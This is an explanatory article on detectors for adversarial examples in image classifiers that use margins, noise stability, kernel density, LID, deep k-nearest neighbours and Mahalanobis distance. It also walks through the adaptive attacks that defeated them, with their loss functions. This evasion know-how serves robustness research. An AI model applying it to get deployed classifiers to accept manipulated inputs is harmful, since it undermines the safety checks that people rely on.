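# Defences against adversarial examples that use distance to the decision boundary

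## What a decision boundary is and how distance to it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the usual example, an attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image-recognition network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it a different label. Researchers described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, also list attacks on speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension.

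A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial example lies just across a boundary from the input it came from. One family of defences, dating back to 2017, uses this geometry to detect adversarial examples. A defender might measure how close an input is to a boundary, check whether its label stays the same under random noise, or look at which known examples lie around it. How well this works depends a good deal on whether attackers place their adversarial examples close to the boundary or well beyond it.

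### Regions, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the standard test set CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. All the inputs that receive the same predicted class make up that class's region.

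The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. Strictly, such a tie affects the predicted class only where no other logit is higher.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. "Margin" is also used for the difference between the highest output score and the runner-up, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). That difference is better called the logit gap, because it is measured in units of score, not distance. A large gap does not guarantee a large margin. If the gap can change by at most L per unit of distance (L is then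 a Lipschitz constant), the margin is at least the gap divided by L. For standard trained networks, however, the provable values of L are so large that this lower bound is too small to be useful.

Two definitions of distance are common. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a small picture by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, the change has an L-infinity size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 0.22. Changing only one value by 0.22 gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size more than fifty times larger. A margin is therefore meaningful only if the norm is stated, and so is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and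 Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* before using both.

### Where attacks stop

A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a wrong label, while a fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change and makes the error as strong as possible within that limit. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, call minimum-distance attacks "zero-confidence" because their results usually land right on the boundary, where the classifier barely prefers the wrong class.

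DeepFool is a minimum-distance attack that follows directly from the geometry. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a classifier whose boundary is flat, so that one formula f(x) = w·x + b decides the class by its sign. The L2 margin is then |f(x)| divided by the length of w, and the shortest way across runs straight along w. A deep network has no such formula, so the attack makes a local one:

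1. At the current point, replace the network with its linear approximation, which the gradients of the logits supply.
2. Compute the distance to each rival class's boundary under that approximation, and pick the nearest.
3. Jump to it, and start again from the new point if the label has not changed.

The jumps tend to converge onto the boundary rather than cross it, so the last step stretches the whole perturbation by 2% to push the point over. For L-infinity, the same procedure divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's length. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though the perturbations it finds in practice are very small.

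The attack of Carlini and Wagner is slower and usually stronger. In its L2 form it searches for the input x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where Z_i is the logit of class i and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The first term penalises distance. The second penalises any shortfall of the target logit against its strongest rival, and the constant c sets the exchange rate between them. A binary search finds a small c that still produces the wrong label. The remaining number, κ, matters a great deal for what follows. At κ = 0 the second term stops rewarding progress as soon as the target class draws level, so the result lies just past the boundary. At larger κ the search continues until the target logit leads by κ, and the point ends up deeper inside the wrong region. Stopping at the border is thus a setting, which an attacker can change.

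Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as maximising the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, over all inputs within the budget. The attacker starts from a random allowed point, takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the point back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step overshoots the budget. Under L-infinity each step is

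x_next = Proj( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) ),

with α the step size and Proj the move back. In their experiments the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, and 100,000 random starts around the same picture finished at very similar losses. Nothing in this procedure halts at the boundary. The attacker keeps going for as long as the loss rises, and so, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes, the results typically lie at the very edge of the allowed set.

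Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared the distance to the nearest boundary point with the distance to an adversarial example. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the picture) as input instead of pixels. They then solved numerically for the closest input at which the two classes tie. For one ship, that point was at an L2 distance of 0.178. Pushing the same ship towards "plane" with a distance limit of 0.5 produced an adversarial example at 0.494, nearly three times as far away. Another picture was 2.14 from the boundary, so it had no adversarial example within the 0.5 limit.

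### What the attacker knows, and how to score a detector

Some defences correct the label of a suspicious input, while others, called detectors, reject inputs they classify as adversarial. Evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate, the share of unmodified inputs it wrongly rejects. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined two early detectors that were neural networks trained on sample attacks, and found that on CIFAR-10 a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%. The detector of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had a higher detection rate but also rejected many clean images. On one CIFAR-10 network, at an L2 budget of 0.5, it caught at least 99% of adversarial examples but had a false positive rate of 93.6%, which fell to 32.2% after the network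 was trained on PGD examples.

Those 2017 figures of 70% and 40% came from attacks that ignored the detector. A white-box attacker, by contrast, knows everything about the classifier and the defence, including the network's weights. An attacker designs an adaptive attack against a particular defence after that defence has been specified, usually by writing a new loss that reaches its maximum only when the input both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

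Many of these defences add random noise or count votes, and both make gradients harder to compute. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard ways around this. If the defence is random, the attacker draws the noise many times, computes a gradient for each draw and follows the average, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smooth function on the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

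### The common form of the defences

Most of these defences compute a number from the classifier's behaviour near the input, or from stored examples near the input, and compare it with a threshold. The designer sets the threshold using natural inputs, so that only an acceptable share of them fall on the wrong side.

Defences differ in the number they compute for an input. Some use the distance to the boundary in the worst direction, the one in which the boundary is closest. A defender can estimate this distance by attacking the incoming input and recording how far the attack had to move it, and treats a short distance as suspicious. Others measure noise stability by adding random noise to the input many times and counting how often the label changes. A third group looks up the training examples closest to the input and checks whether their classes agree with the classifier's prediction. A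 defender who uses noise can also try to correct the label by returning the majority vote of the noisy copies.

These defences assume that natural inputs lie well inside their regions and adversarial ones do not. By 2019, however, researchers had found adversarial examples that lie farther from the boundary than natural inputs. The assumption is reasonable for attacks that stop at the boundary, but much less so for PGD.

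### Why nobody computes the exact distance

The margin is easy to define but very hard to compute. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass on positive signals and otherwise output zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, such a network is a linear function, and finding the nearest boundary point within that pattern is simple. But the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and in the worst case an exact solver has to check all of them for a closer boundary point.

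Earlier work, summarised by Weng and colleagues, showed that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm runs in polynomial time in the worst case. Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the distance is hard. For distance in the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves under a standard assumption of complexity theory that hard networks with a single hidden layer remain hard after small random noise is added to every weight, so the difficulty does not depend on rare, exact arrangements of weights. These worst-case results leave open how hard it is to verify a typical trained network.

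In 2017 an exact solver could need a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used such a solver to find true minimum distances, put the limit at a few hundred nodes. Verifiers have improved a lot since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that include image networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers. Most of the image problems only check whether any change within a given radius alters the label, so a defender would have to repeat the check at many radii to estimate a margin. For vision transformers, a more recent architecture, the proposers cut the networks to two or three layers, set the L-infinity radius at 1/255, and allow up to 100 seconds per image, which is too long for a detector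 that must answer every incoming query.

Defenders therefore use approximations, and the one that needs the least computation is a single linearised step, whose length is the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared this estimate with the distances to boundary points they had computed on their ship-and-plane network. It was too small by a factor of about 2 for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for inputs farther away. The direction of the step was much more useful than its length. When they followed it until the label changed, the distance averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point they knew, although for 7% of the data the search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

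The next option is to run a full minimum-distance attack. An adversarial example at distance d proves that the margin is at most d, but the attack may have missed a closer one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore run several attacks on each input and keep the smallest distance found. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, has the same limitation, since a better attack can only lower it. The algorithms of Weng and colleagues instead give a lower bound on the margin by certifying a radius within which no adversarial example exists. On small networks, that radius came within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact margin and was computed more than 10,000 times as fast.

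The third substitute is sampling, in which a defender adds noise to an input and counts how often the label changes. This estimates how much of the surrounding space belongs to other classes, which need not track the distance to the nearest point on the boundary. How closely the two agree depends on the boundary's shape. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries near adversarial examples were curved in ordinary networks, and flatter and farther away in networks trained on adversarial examples.

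### A worked example on a flat boundary

If the decision boundary is flat, the distance to it can be computed exactly. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and let f(x) = w·x + b be the logit for class A minus the logit for class B, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The classifier chooses A where f is positive and B where it is negative. The input x = (3, 1) gives f(x) = 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so it belongs to A. Dividing 8 by the length of w, which is 5, gives an L2 margin of 1.6. The nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28).

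If we now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each number, only the part of the noise that points along w can change the label, because the rest moves the input parallel to the boundary. That part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so the label flips whenever it moves the input more than 1.6 towards the boundary. The probability of this is Φ(−1.6), or about 5.5%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same reasoning holds in any number of dimensions. In a picture of 3,072 numbers, noise of this strength has a typical length of about 55, but on a flat boundary it still flips the label with probability Φ(−margin), so the margin and the flip probability can each be calculated from the other.

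A minimum-distance attack that stops 0.1 past the boundary moves the input by 1.7, to (1.98, −0.36). The classifier now labels the input B, but with a margin of only 0.1, and noise returns the label to A with probability Φ(−0.1), about 46%. Either the small margin or the label's instability under noise makes this point easy to detect.

An attacker with an L2 budget of 3.2 can do better by continuing in the same direction until the input is as far beyond the boundary as it was in front of it at the start. The input ends at (1.08, −1.56), the mirror image of the original, where f equals −8.

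| Point | Distance moved | Predicted class | Margin | Chance that noise flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (3, 1) | 0 | A | 1.6 | 5.5% |
| Just past the boundary, (1.98, −0.36) | 1.7 | B | 0.1 | 46% |
| Mirror image, (1.08, −1.56) | 3.2 | B | 1.6 | 5.5% |

Any threshold on margin or noise stability that accepts the original also accepts the mirror image, because both measures are the same at the two points. The gradient of the loss points along −w everywhere, so ordinary PGD with an L2 budget of 3.2 ends exactly at the mirror image, as does the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 8 and a large enough c. On a flat boundary, both signals therefore fail once the budget is twice the margin.

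## From 2017: Comparing an input with nearby training examples

In the flat-boundary example, the mirror image at (1.08, −1.56) was as far from the boundary as the original input, so a defender could not detect it from its margin or its noise stability. The classifier labels this point B, and a defender who has kept the training data can also check whether any training examples of B lie nearby. If none do, the label has little support. Several detectors from 2017 and 2018 use this idea. They compare a new input with stored examples and reject it if the examples of its predicted class are too far away or surround it in an unusual pattern, or if too many nearby examples belong to other classes.

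Most of these defences compare inputs using the network's internal features. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images belong to the same class. A network processes an input in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers, and the later layers tend to place inputs of the same class close together. Below, φ(x) is the list that a chosen layer outputs for input x. The drawback of using φ is that it is part of the network under attack, and a small change in the pixels can move φ(x) a long way.

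### Kernel density estimates

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how densely the training data lie around an input. If the classifier assigns x to class t, and X_t is the set of n training examples of that class, the density estimate is

K(x) = (1/n) · Σ over x_i in X_t of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² ),

where φ is the output of the last hidden layer. Each training example contributes a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if its features nearly coincide with those of x and close to 0 if they are far apart. The bandwidth σ sets the scale. With a very small σ, the estimate is high only right beside individual training examples, and with a very large one it is much the same everywhere. The detector rejects x if K(x) falls below a threshold. Only examples of the predicted class count, so if an attacker makes the network label a cat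 as a dog, the detector compares the picture with dogs.

Density tells the defender how near an input is to the data of its predicted class, which is a different quantity from the margin. Feinman and colleagues distinguished three places where an adversarial example could end up:

- far from the data of the new class, where a low density should expose it;
- close to the new class's data and also close to the boundary, where the density may look normal but the classifier's output is unstable;
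- close to the new class's data and far from the boundary, where neither signal helps much.

They still had reasons to expect that inputs near the data would tend to be farther from the boundary. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A change that means nothing to a person should push the image off that surface, where the network has seen no examples and its boundary is unreliable. Tanay and Griffin had argued in 2016 that adversarial examples lie where a class boundary is close to the edge of the data. Feinman and colleagues also tracked a few handwritten digits at each step of an attack. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the predicted label changed.

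They added a second signal, dropout uncertainty, to cover inputs close to the boundary. The defender runs the network 50 times, switching off a random subset of its units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. They then compared two versions of the Basic Iterative Method, an attack that works much like PGD. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that looked more suspicious than the original pictures, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

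| Attack | Dataset | Lower density than the original | Higher dropout uncertainty than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the boundary | MNIST | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Continues past it | MNIST | 90.5% | 60.7% |
| Stops at the boundary | CIFAR-10 | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| Continues past it | CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that went further made the network's output steadier than on the original picture in 96% of cases, much as expected from the flat-boundary example. Yet the density fell in almost every case. This is good evidence that stored data can supplement boundary-based signals, at least against an attacker who takes no account of them.

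The final detector combined both signals. Feinman and colleagues measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random unmodified or noisy input. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Across several attacks, the detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

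Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including those based on these two signals. Three of the ten used a second neural network to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two, including the density estimate, compared the statistics of natural and adversarial inputs. Of the last two, one relied on dropout and the other on blurring the image. Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who ignored it, then against one who knew everything about it, and in some cases against one who knew the method but had different training data.

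On CIFAR-10 the density estimate failed the first of these tests. For 80% of the images, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse, with 92.4% of examples from a Carlini-Wagner attack having a lower density. The set-ups differed in at least two ways. Feinman's group used the version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, on a network with 82.6% accuracy, while Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version on a network with 91.5%. It is hard to choose a threshold for density if adversarial examples can score higher than the originals in one ordinary set-up and lower in another.

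On MNIST the detector did catch attacks that ignored it, so the attacker had to adapt. Carlini and Wagner added a term to the quantity that their attack minimises:

max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log K over the training set. The term is positive while the adversarial example has a lower density than the typical training image, and drops to zero once it no longer does. They ran the attack in two stages. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught, and then used it as the starting point for the full problem. This evaded the detector at a mean L2 distance of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. At that size people begin to notice the changes, so the defence had some effect on MNIST. Keeping it secret would have added little, however. An attacker who estimated the density from 5% of the training data, none of which the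 defender had used, succeeded with equally small changes.

Carlini and Wagner suggested that the density estimate did better on MNIST because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of a network, and earlier work had found similar classifiers fairly robust on these simple digits. Another detector's results on MNIST were more seriously misleading. PCA had shown that adversarial digits differ from natural ones in the directions in which natural digits vary least. Those directions turned out to be mostly pixels at the edge of the picture, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST. The attacks had changed these pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave them alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

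Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to evade. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack on it. That attack failed because the uncertainty score depends on output probabilities that vary by several orders of magnitude, so the attacker could not balance the terms of the loss. Carlini and Wagner then removed the score from the attack. They fixed several random dropout patterns, treated each as a separate network, and searched for an input that all of them would misclassify in the same way. This fooled the defence 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed a mean L2 distance of 1.1, about five times the undefended figure but still too small for a person to see. A fully informed attacker evaded all ten detectors, though Carlini and Wagner described dropout as the only one they had not completely broken.

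### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density depends on how close the neighbours are, but not on how they are arranged. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) gave an example with two points, one normal and one adversarial. Each had 50 neighbours within a fixed radius, and the two points had the same average distance to their neighbours and the same kernel density. But the data around the adversarial point seemed to fill more dimensions than the data around the normal point, which spread out as if along a line or a thin sheet.

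Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, puts a number on this difference. In a space of m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius r. If data are spread evenly, doubling the radius therefore takes in 2^m times as many points, and a count of points at two radii reveals m. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The LID of x is the limit of

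r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. When F(r) is a constant times r^m, this expression equals m exactly. Real data supply only a finite number of neighbours, so Ma and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood estimate from the distances r_1 to r_k of the k nearest ones:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ from i = 1 to k of ln( r_i / r_k ) ].

Suppose an input lies on a line of data and its four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0, which average −0.59, so the estimate is 1.7. With many evenly spaced neighbours, it would approach 1, the true dimension of a line. If the input moves a distance of 3 perpendicular to the line, the same neighbours are at distances of about 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5. These distances are more alike, so the logarithms average −0.24 and the estimate rises to 4.2. Only the ratios between distances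 matter, so multiplying all of them by ten would not change the estimate.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID for a similar reason. An attacker can alter every pixel independently and so tends to leave the surface on which natural images lie. The neighbours of the altered image then come from several classes' surfaces, and together they span more dimensions than any one of them. The resulting detector works as follows:

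1. Draw a batch of 100 natural training examples.
2. At every layer of the network, find the 20 or 30 members of the batch closest to the input and compute the LID. The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by this count, so each input yields 26 numbers.
3. Pass these numbers to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that the designer has trained on natural, noisy and adversarial examples.

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, this gave an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, compared with 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7% for density and dropout uncertainty combined. A LID detector trained only on a simple one-step attack could also detect more complex ones. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 91.6% against the iterative attack that continues past the boundary. The equivalent detector based on dropout uncertainty scored 2.65%, so it almost always ranked adversarial examples as safer than natural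 images.

Ma and colleagues also tested their own adaptive attack, which added the LID score to the Carlini-Wagner objective. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed on every image in all three datasets. When the detector used only one layer, the attack failed on 100%, 95.7% and 97.2% of the images in the three datasets.

These failure rates were a warning sign, because the Carlini-Wagner attack has no upper limit on distance and should always succeed eventually. When it fails, the search has probably got stuck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced the problem to the neighbour search. The gradient of the LID score shows how to change the distances to the input's current neighbours, but a low score may require an entirely different set of neighbours, and the gradient gives no information about those.

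They therefore left out the LID term, ignoring the detector, and made ordinary high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie well inside the wrong class's region. On CIFAR-10, within an L-infinity budget of 0.015 (just under four brightness steps out of 255), accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these adversarial examples as natural, compared with 98% of unmodified images. (The same paper's summary table lists 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, which does not quite fit, since a larger budget should not help the defender.) In the toy example, an input that has moved far enough to sit among another class's features may again have neighbours at distances like 1, 2, 3 and 4, which suggests why this attack can work.

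Athalye and colleagues report that LID's designers replied, in a personal communication, that they had not intended LID as a defence. The LID paper describes the detector as a proof of concept and leaves robustness to different levels of attack confidence for future work. But it also presents the failed adaptive attack as evidence that the detector is hard to evade, so the test by Athalye and colleagues seems fair.

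An obvious fix is to train the detector on high-confidence examples as well. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this with the Carlini-Wagner confidence setting κ. Even when they trained and tested the detector at the same κ, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 65% at κ = 10 and 43% at κ = 20. When they trained it on five values of κ together, the detection rate at κ = 0 dropped to 45% and was no higher at any other setting. Against a variant of the attack that also penalises the L1 norm, the detector detected only 43% of examples at κ = 0, even though it had been trained on the same attack. Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so these results are hard to compare with those from other experiments, but they cast doubt on whether better training data would have made the method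 work.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours to make the prediction as well as to judge it. They reasoned that an adversarial picture of a panda still looks like a panda at the input, so if the network labels it a school bus, some layer must have moved it from the pandas to the buses. A defender who looks up the nearest training examples at every layer should see their labels change from one layer to another. To avoid this, an attacker would have to make the input resemble the wrong class at every layer, including the early ones that respond to simple shapes and edges, which might require a visible change.

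The method, DkNN for short, leaves the trained network as it is and adds the following steps:

1. Store the output of every layer for every training example.
2. For a new input, find the k training examples with the most similar output at each layer, using the angle between the two lists of numbers as the measure. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
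4. Compare α(x, j) with the same count for a calibration set of natural examples and their true labels, which the designer has kept out of training. The share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high is p_j(x).
5. Predict the label with the largest p_j(x). That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 4 so that a three-layer network classifies it as a 9. Of its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, 70 are 4s at the first layer, 35 at the second and 5 at the third, and the rest are 9s. Across the three layers, 110 neighbours have a label other than 9 and 115 have a label other than 4, so DkNN predicts 9. If only 15 of 750 calibration digits had 110 or more neighbours with a label different from their own, the credibility of this prediction is 2%.

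DkNN was about as accurate as the plain network. It scored 99.1% on MNIST, compared with the network's 99.2%, and did slightly better than the network on SVHN and a set of traffic signs. On inputs unlike the training data, DkNN's credibility scores stayed below 10%, while the network's own probabilities were between 20% and 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also found low credibility for adversarial examples from existing attacks, and reported that adaptive attacks often had to change what the picture showed.

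Their adaptive attack picked a training example of another class and tried to match its output at the first layer, in the hope that the later layers would follow. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that this asks for more than the attacker needs. It is enough for most of the neighbours to have the wrong label, whichever examples they are. The difficulty is that a training example either is among the k nearest or is not, and a yes-or-no vote has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth one and searched for the change δ that minimises

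Σ over examples i and layers λ of w_i · s( ‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ )

within the budget. Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and η_λ is the typical distance to the k-th neighbour at that layer. The function s is a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from negative to positive, so an example that is well inside the neighbourhood adds almost nothing to the sum and one well outside adds almost its full weight. The weight w_i is 1 for examples of the class the attacker wants and −1 for others. Minimising the sum thus draws the target class into the neighbourhood and pushes other examples out.

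On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, this attack reduced the accuracy of DkNN from 98.8% to 17.4%, whereas the earlier adaptive attack had left it at 88.9%. An L2 version reduced accuracy to zero with a mean distance of 2.16. These changes to the images are fairly large, and Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that a few of the altered images might look like a different digit to a person too, such as a 4 whose top has closed so that it resembles a 9.

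The credibility scores did not make the defence effective. Natural digits had a mean credibility of 0.66, while the smallest L2 perturbations had a mean of 0.05, a difference that a detector could use. But as with margins, larger perturbations were harder to detect. When the attacker used a larger, fixed L2 allowance, with a mean distance of 3.38, accuracy was still 0.6% and the mean credibility rose to 0.38. Credibility is a rank among natural examples, so a threshold of 0.38 could reject up to about 38% of natural inputs.

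The same experiments show that the weakness lay in the network's features. Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that worked directly on pixels, and it took a mean L2 distance of 6.57 to reduce its accuracy to 9.9%. That is three times the distance that defeated DkNN completely. The network's features raised accuracy on natural digits from 95.7% to 98.8%, but they also let an attacker reach the wrong neighbours with smaller changes to the image. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner therefore proposed running the neighbour search on the features of a network in which small changes in the pixels produce only small changes in the features.

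### Mahalanobis distance to class means

A simpler detector keeps only a summary of the training data. Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2018, for adversarial examples as well as for inputs unlike anything in the training set. The designer computes the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The distance of an input from the data is then

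d(x) = min over classes c of √( (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ),

and the detector rejects inputs with a large d(x). This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated to it, of 0.5, then a shift of 2 counts as 1 in the first feature and as 4 in the second.

Under this formula, distance to the data can differ from distance to a boundary. Let class A have its mean at (−2, 0) and class B at (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions and a classifier that chooses the nearer mean. The boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. An input with features (2, 6) is 2 units from that line, as far as the mean of B is, but 6 units from the nearest mean. A boundary-based detector would accept it and a Mahalanobis detector would reject it. To pass both,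 an attacker needs to move the second feature back towards 0, and can find that direction from the smooth gradient of d(x). Unlike LID or DkNN, the Mahalanobis detector has no neighbour search to obstruct a gradient-based attack.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (July 2026) ran this attack. Unlike the inputs discussed so far, these had large, plainly visible changes, with a minimum size instead of a maximum, and the network had to keep the correct label. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a standard image network. At an L2 size of about 12, the pictures were mostly coloured noise. In a pilot with five participants, people recognised only 9% of images at this level of change, while the network still labelled all of them correctly with nearly full confidence.

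Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, with a threshold that Borji had set to reject 5% of natural images. It also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD examples whose attacker had ignored it. Borji then added the distance to the attacker's objective, so that the attack minimised

loss(x′, correct label) + λ · d(x′)

while keeping the change at least as large as before. With λ = 0.001, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The network still labelled every image correctly, and the size of the change stayed at about 12. The attack worked equally well up to λ = 0.01, with 99% of images keeping their label at 0.02, but at 0.05 the penalty began to dominate and the figure fell to 77%.

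The attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters. Borji fitted a second Mahalanobis detector on separate data, and its detection rate also fell from 100% to 0%. A detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of images when the attack targeted only the last hidden layer, but none when it targeted both layers. The result was the same for a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples. On a small vision transformer, the detection rate started at 43% and also fell to zero.

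A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity, which DkNN also uses, flagged none of the images even before the attacker adapted. Cosine similarity compares the directions of feature lists and ignores their lengths, and the features of these images pointed in much the same direction as those of training examples. The choice of distance measure therefore strongly affects whether a feature-based detector counts an input as far from the data.

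This evidence is indirect for the usual threat, small perturbations that cause a wrong label, because Borji did not run the adaptive attack on them. Borji's attacker could change an input by any amount and never had to move it across a decision boundary. The experiment shows that an attacker can easily lower the Mahalanobis distance when large changes are allowed, but not how large a change an ordinary attacker would need. The stronger evidence on small perturbations concerns the related detectors, especially the failure of LID at a perturbation budget of 0.015.

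Testing with an adaptive attacker, as Borji did, is better than stopping at the 100% detection rate. Nie and colleagues, who produced the same kind of image in 2025 for much larger networks, did not test any such detector. Borji also found that even an adaptive test can mislead. A version of the Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the attack, flagging 100% of the adapted images whatever the value of λ. But Borji had set its threshold on the same data used to fit it, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new natural images. With a threshold set on held-out images, its detection rate also fell to zero.

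## 2017 to 2018: Voting over the region around an input

Most methods that compare an input with training data can at most reject it, and someone then has to decide what to do with it. A self-driving car cannot stop and ask a person to label a traffic light. Cao and Gong (2017) raised this objection to detectors in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* and proposed a defence that always returns a label and needs no stored examples. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them with the ordinary network, and returns the most common label.

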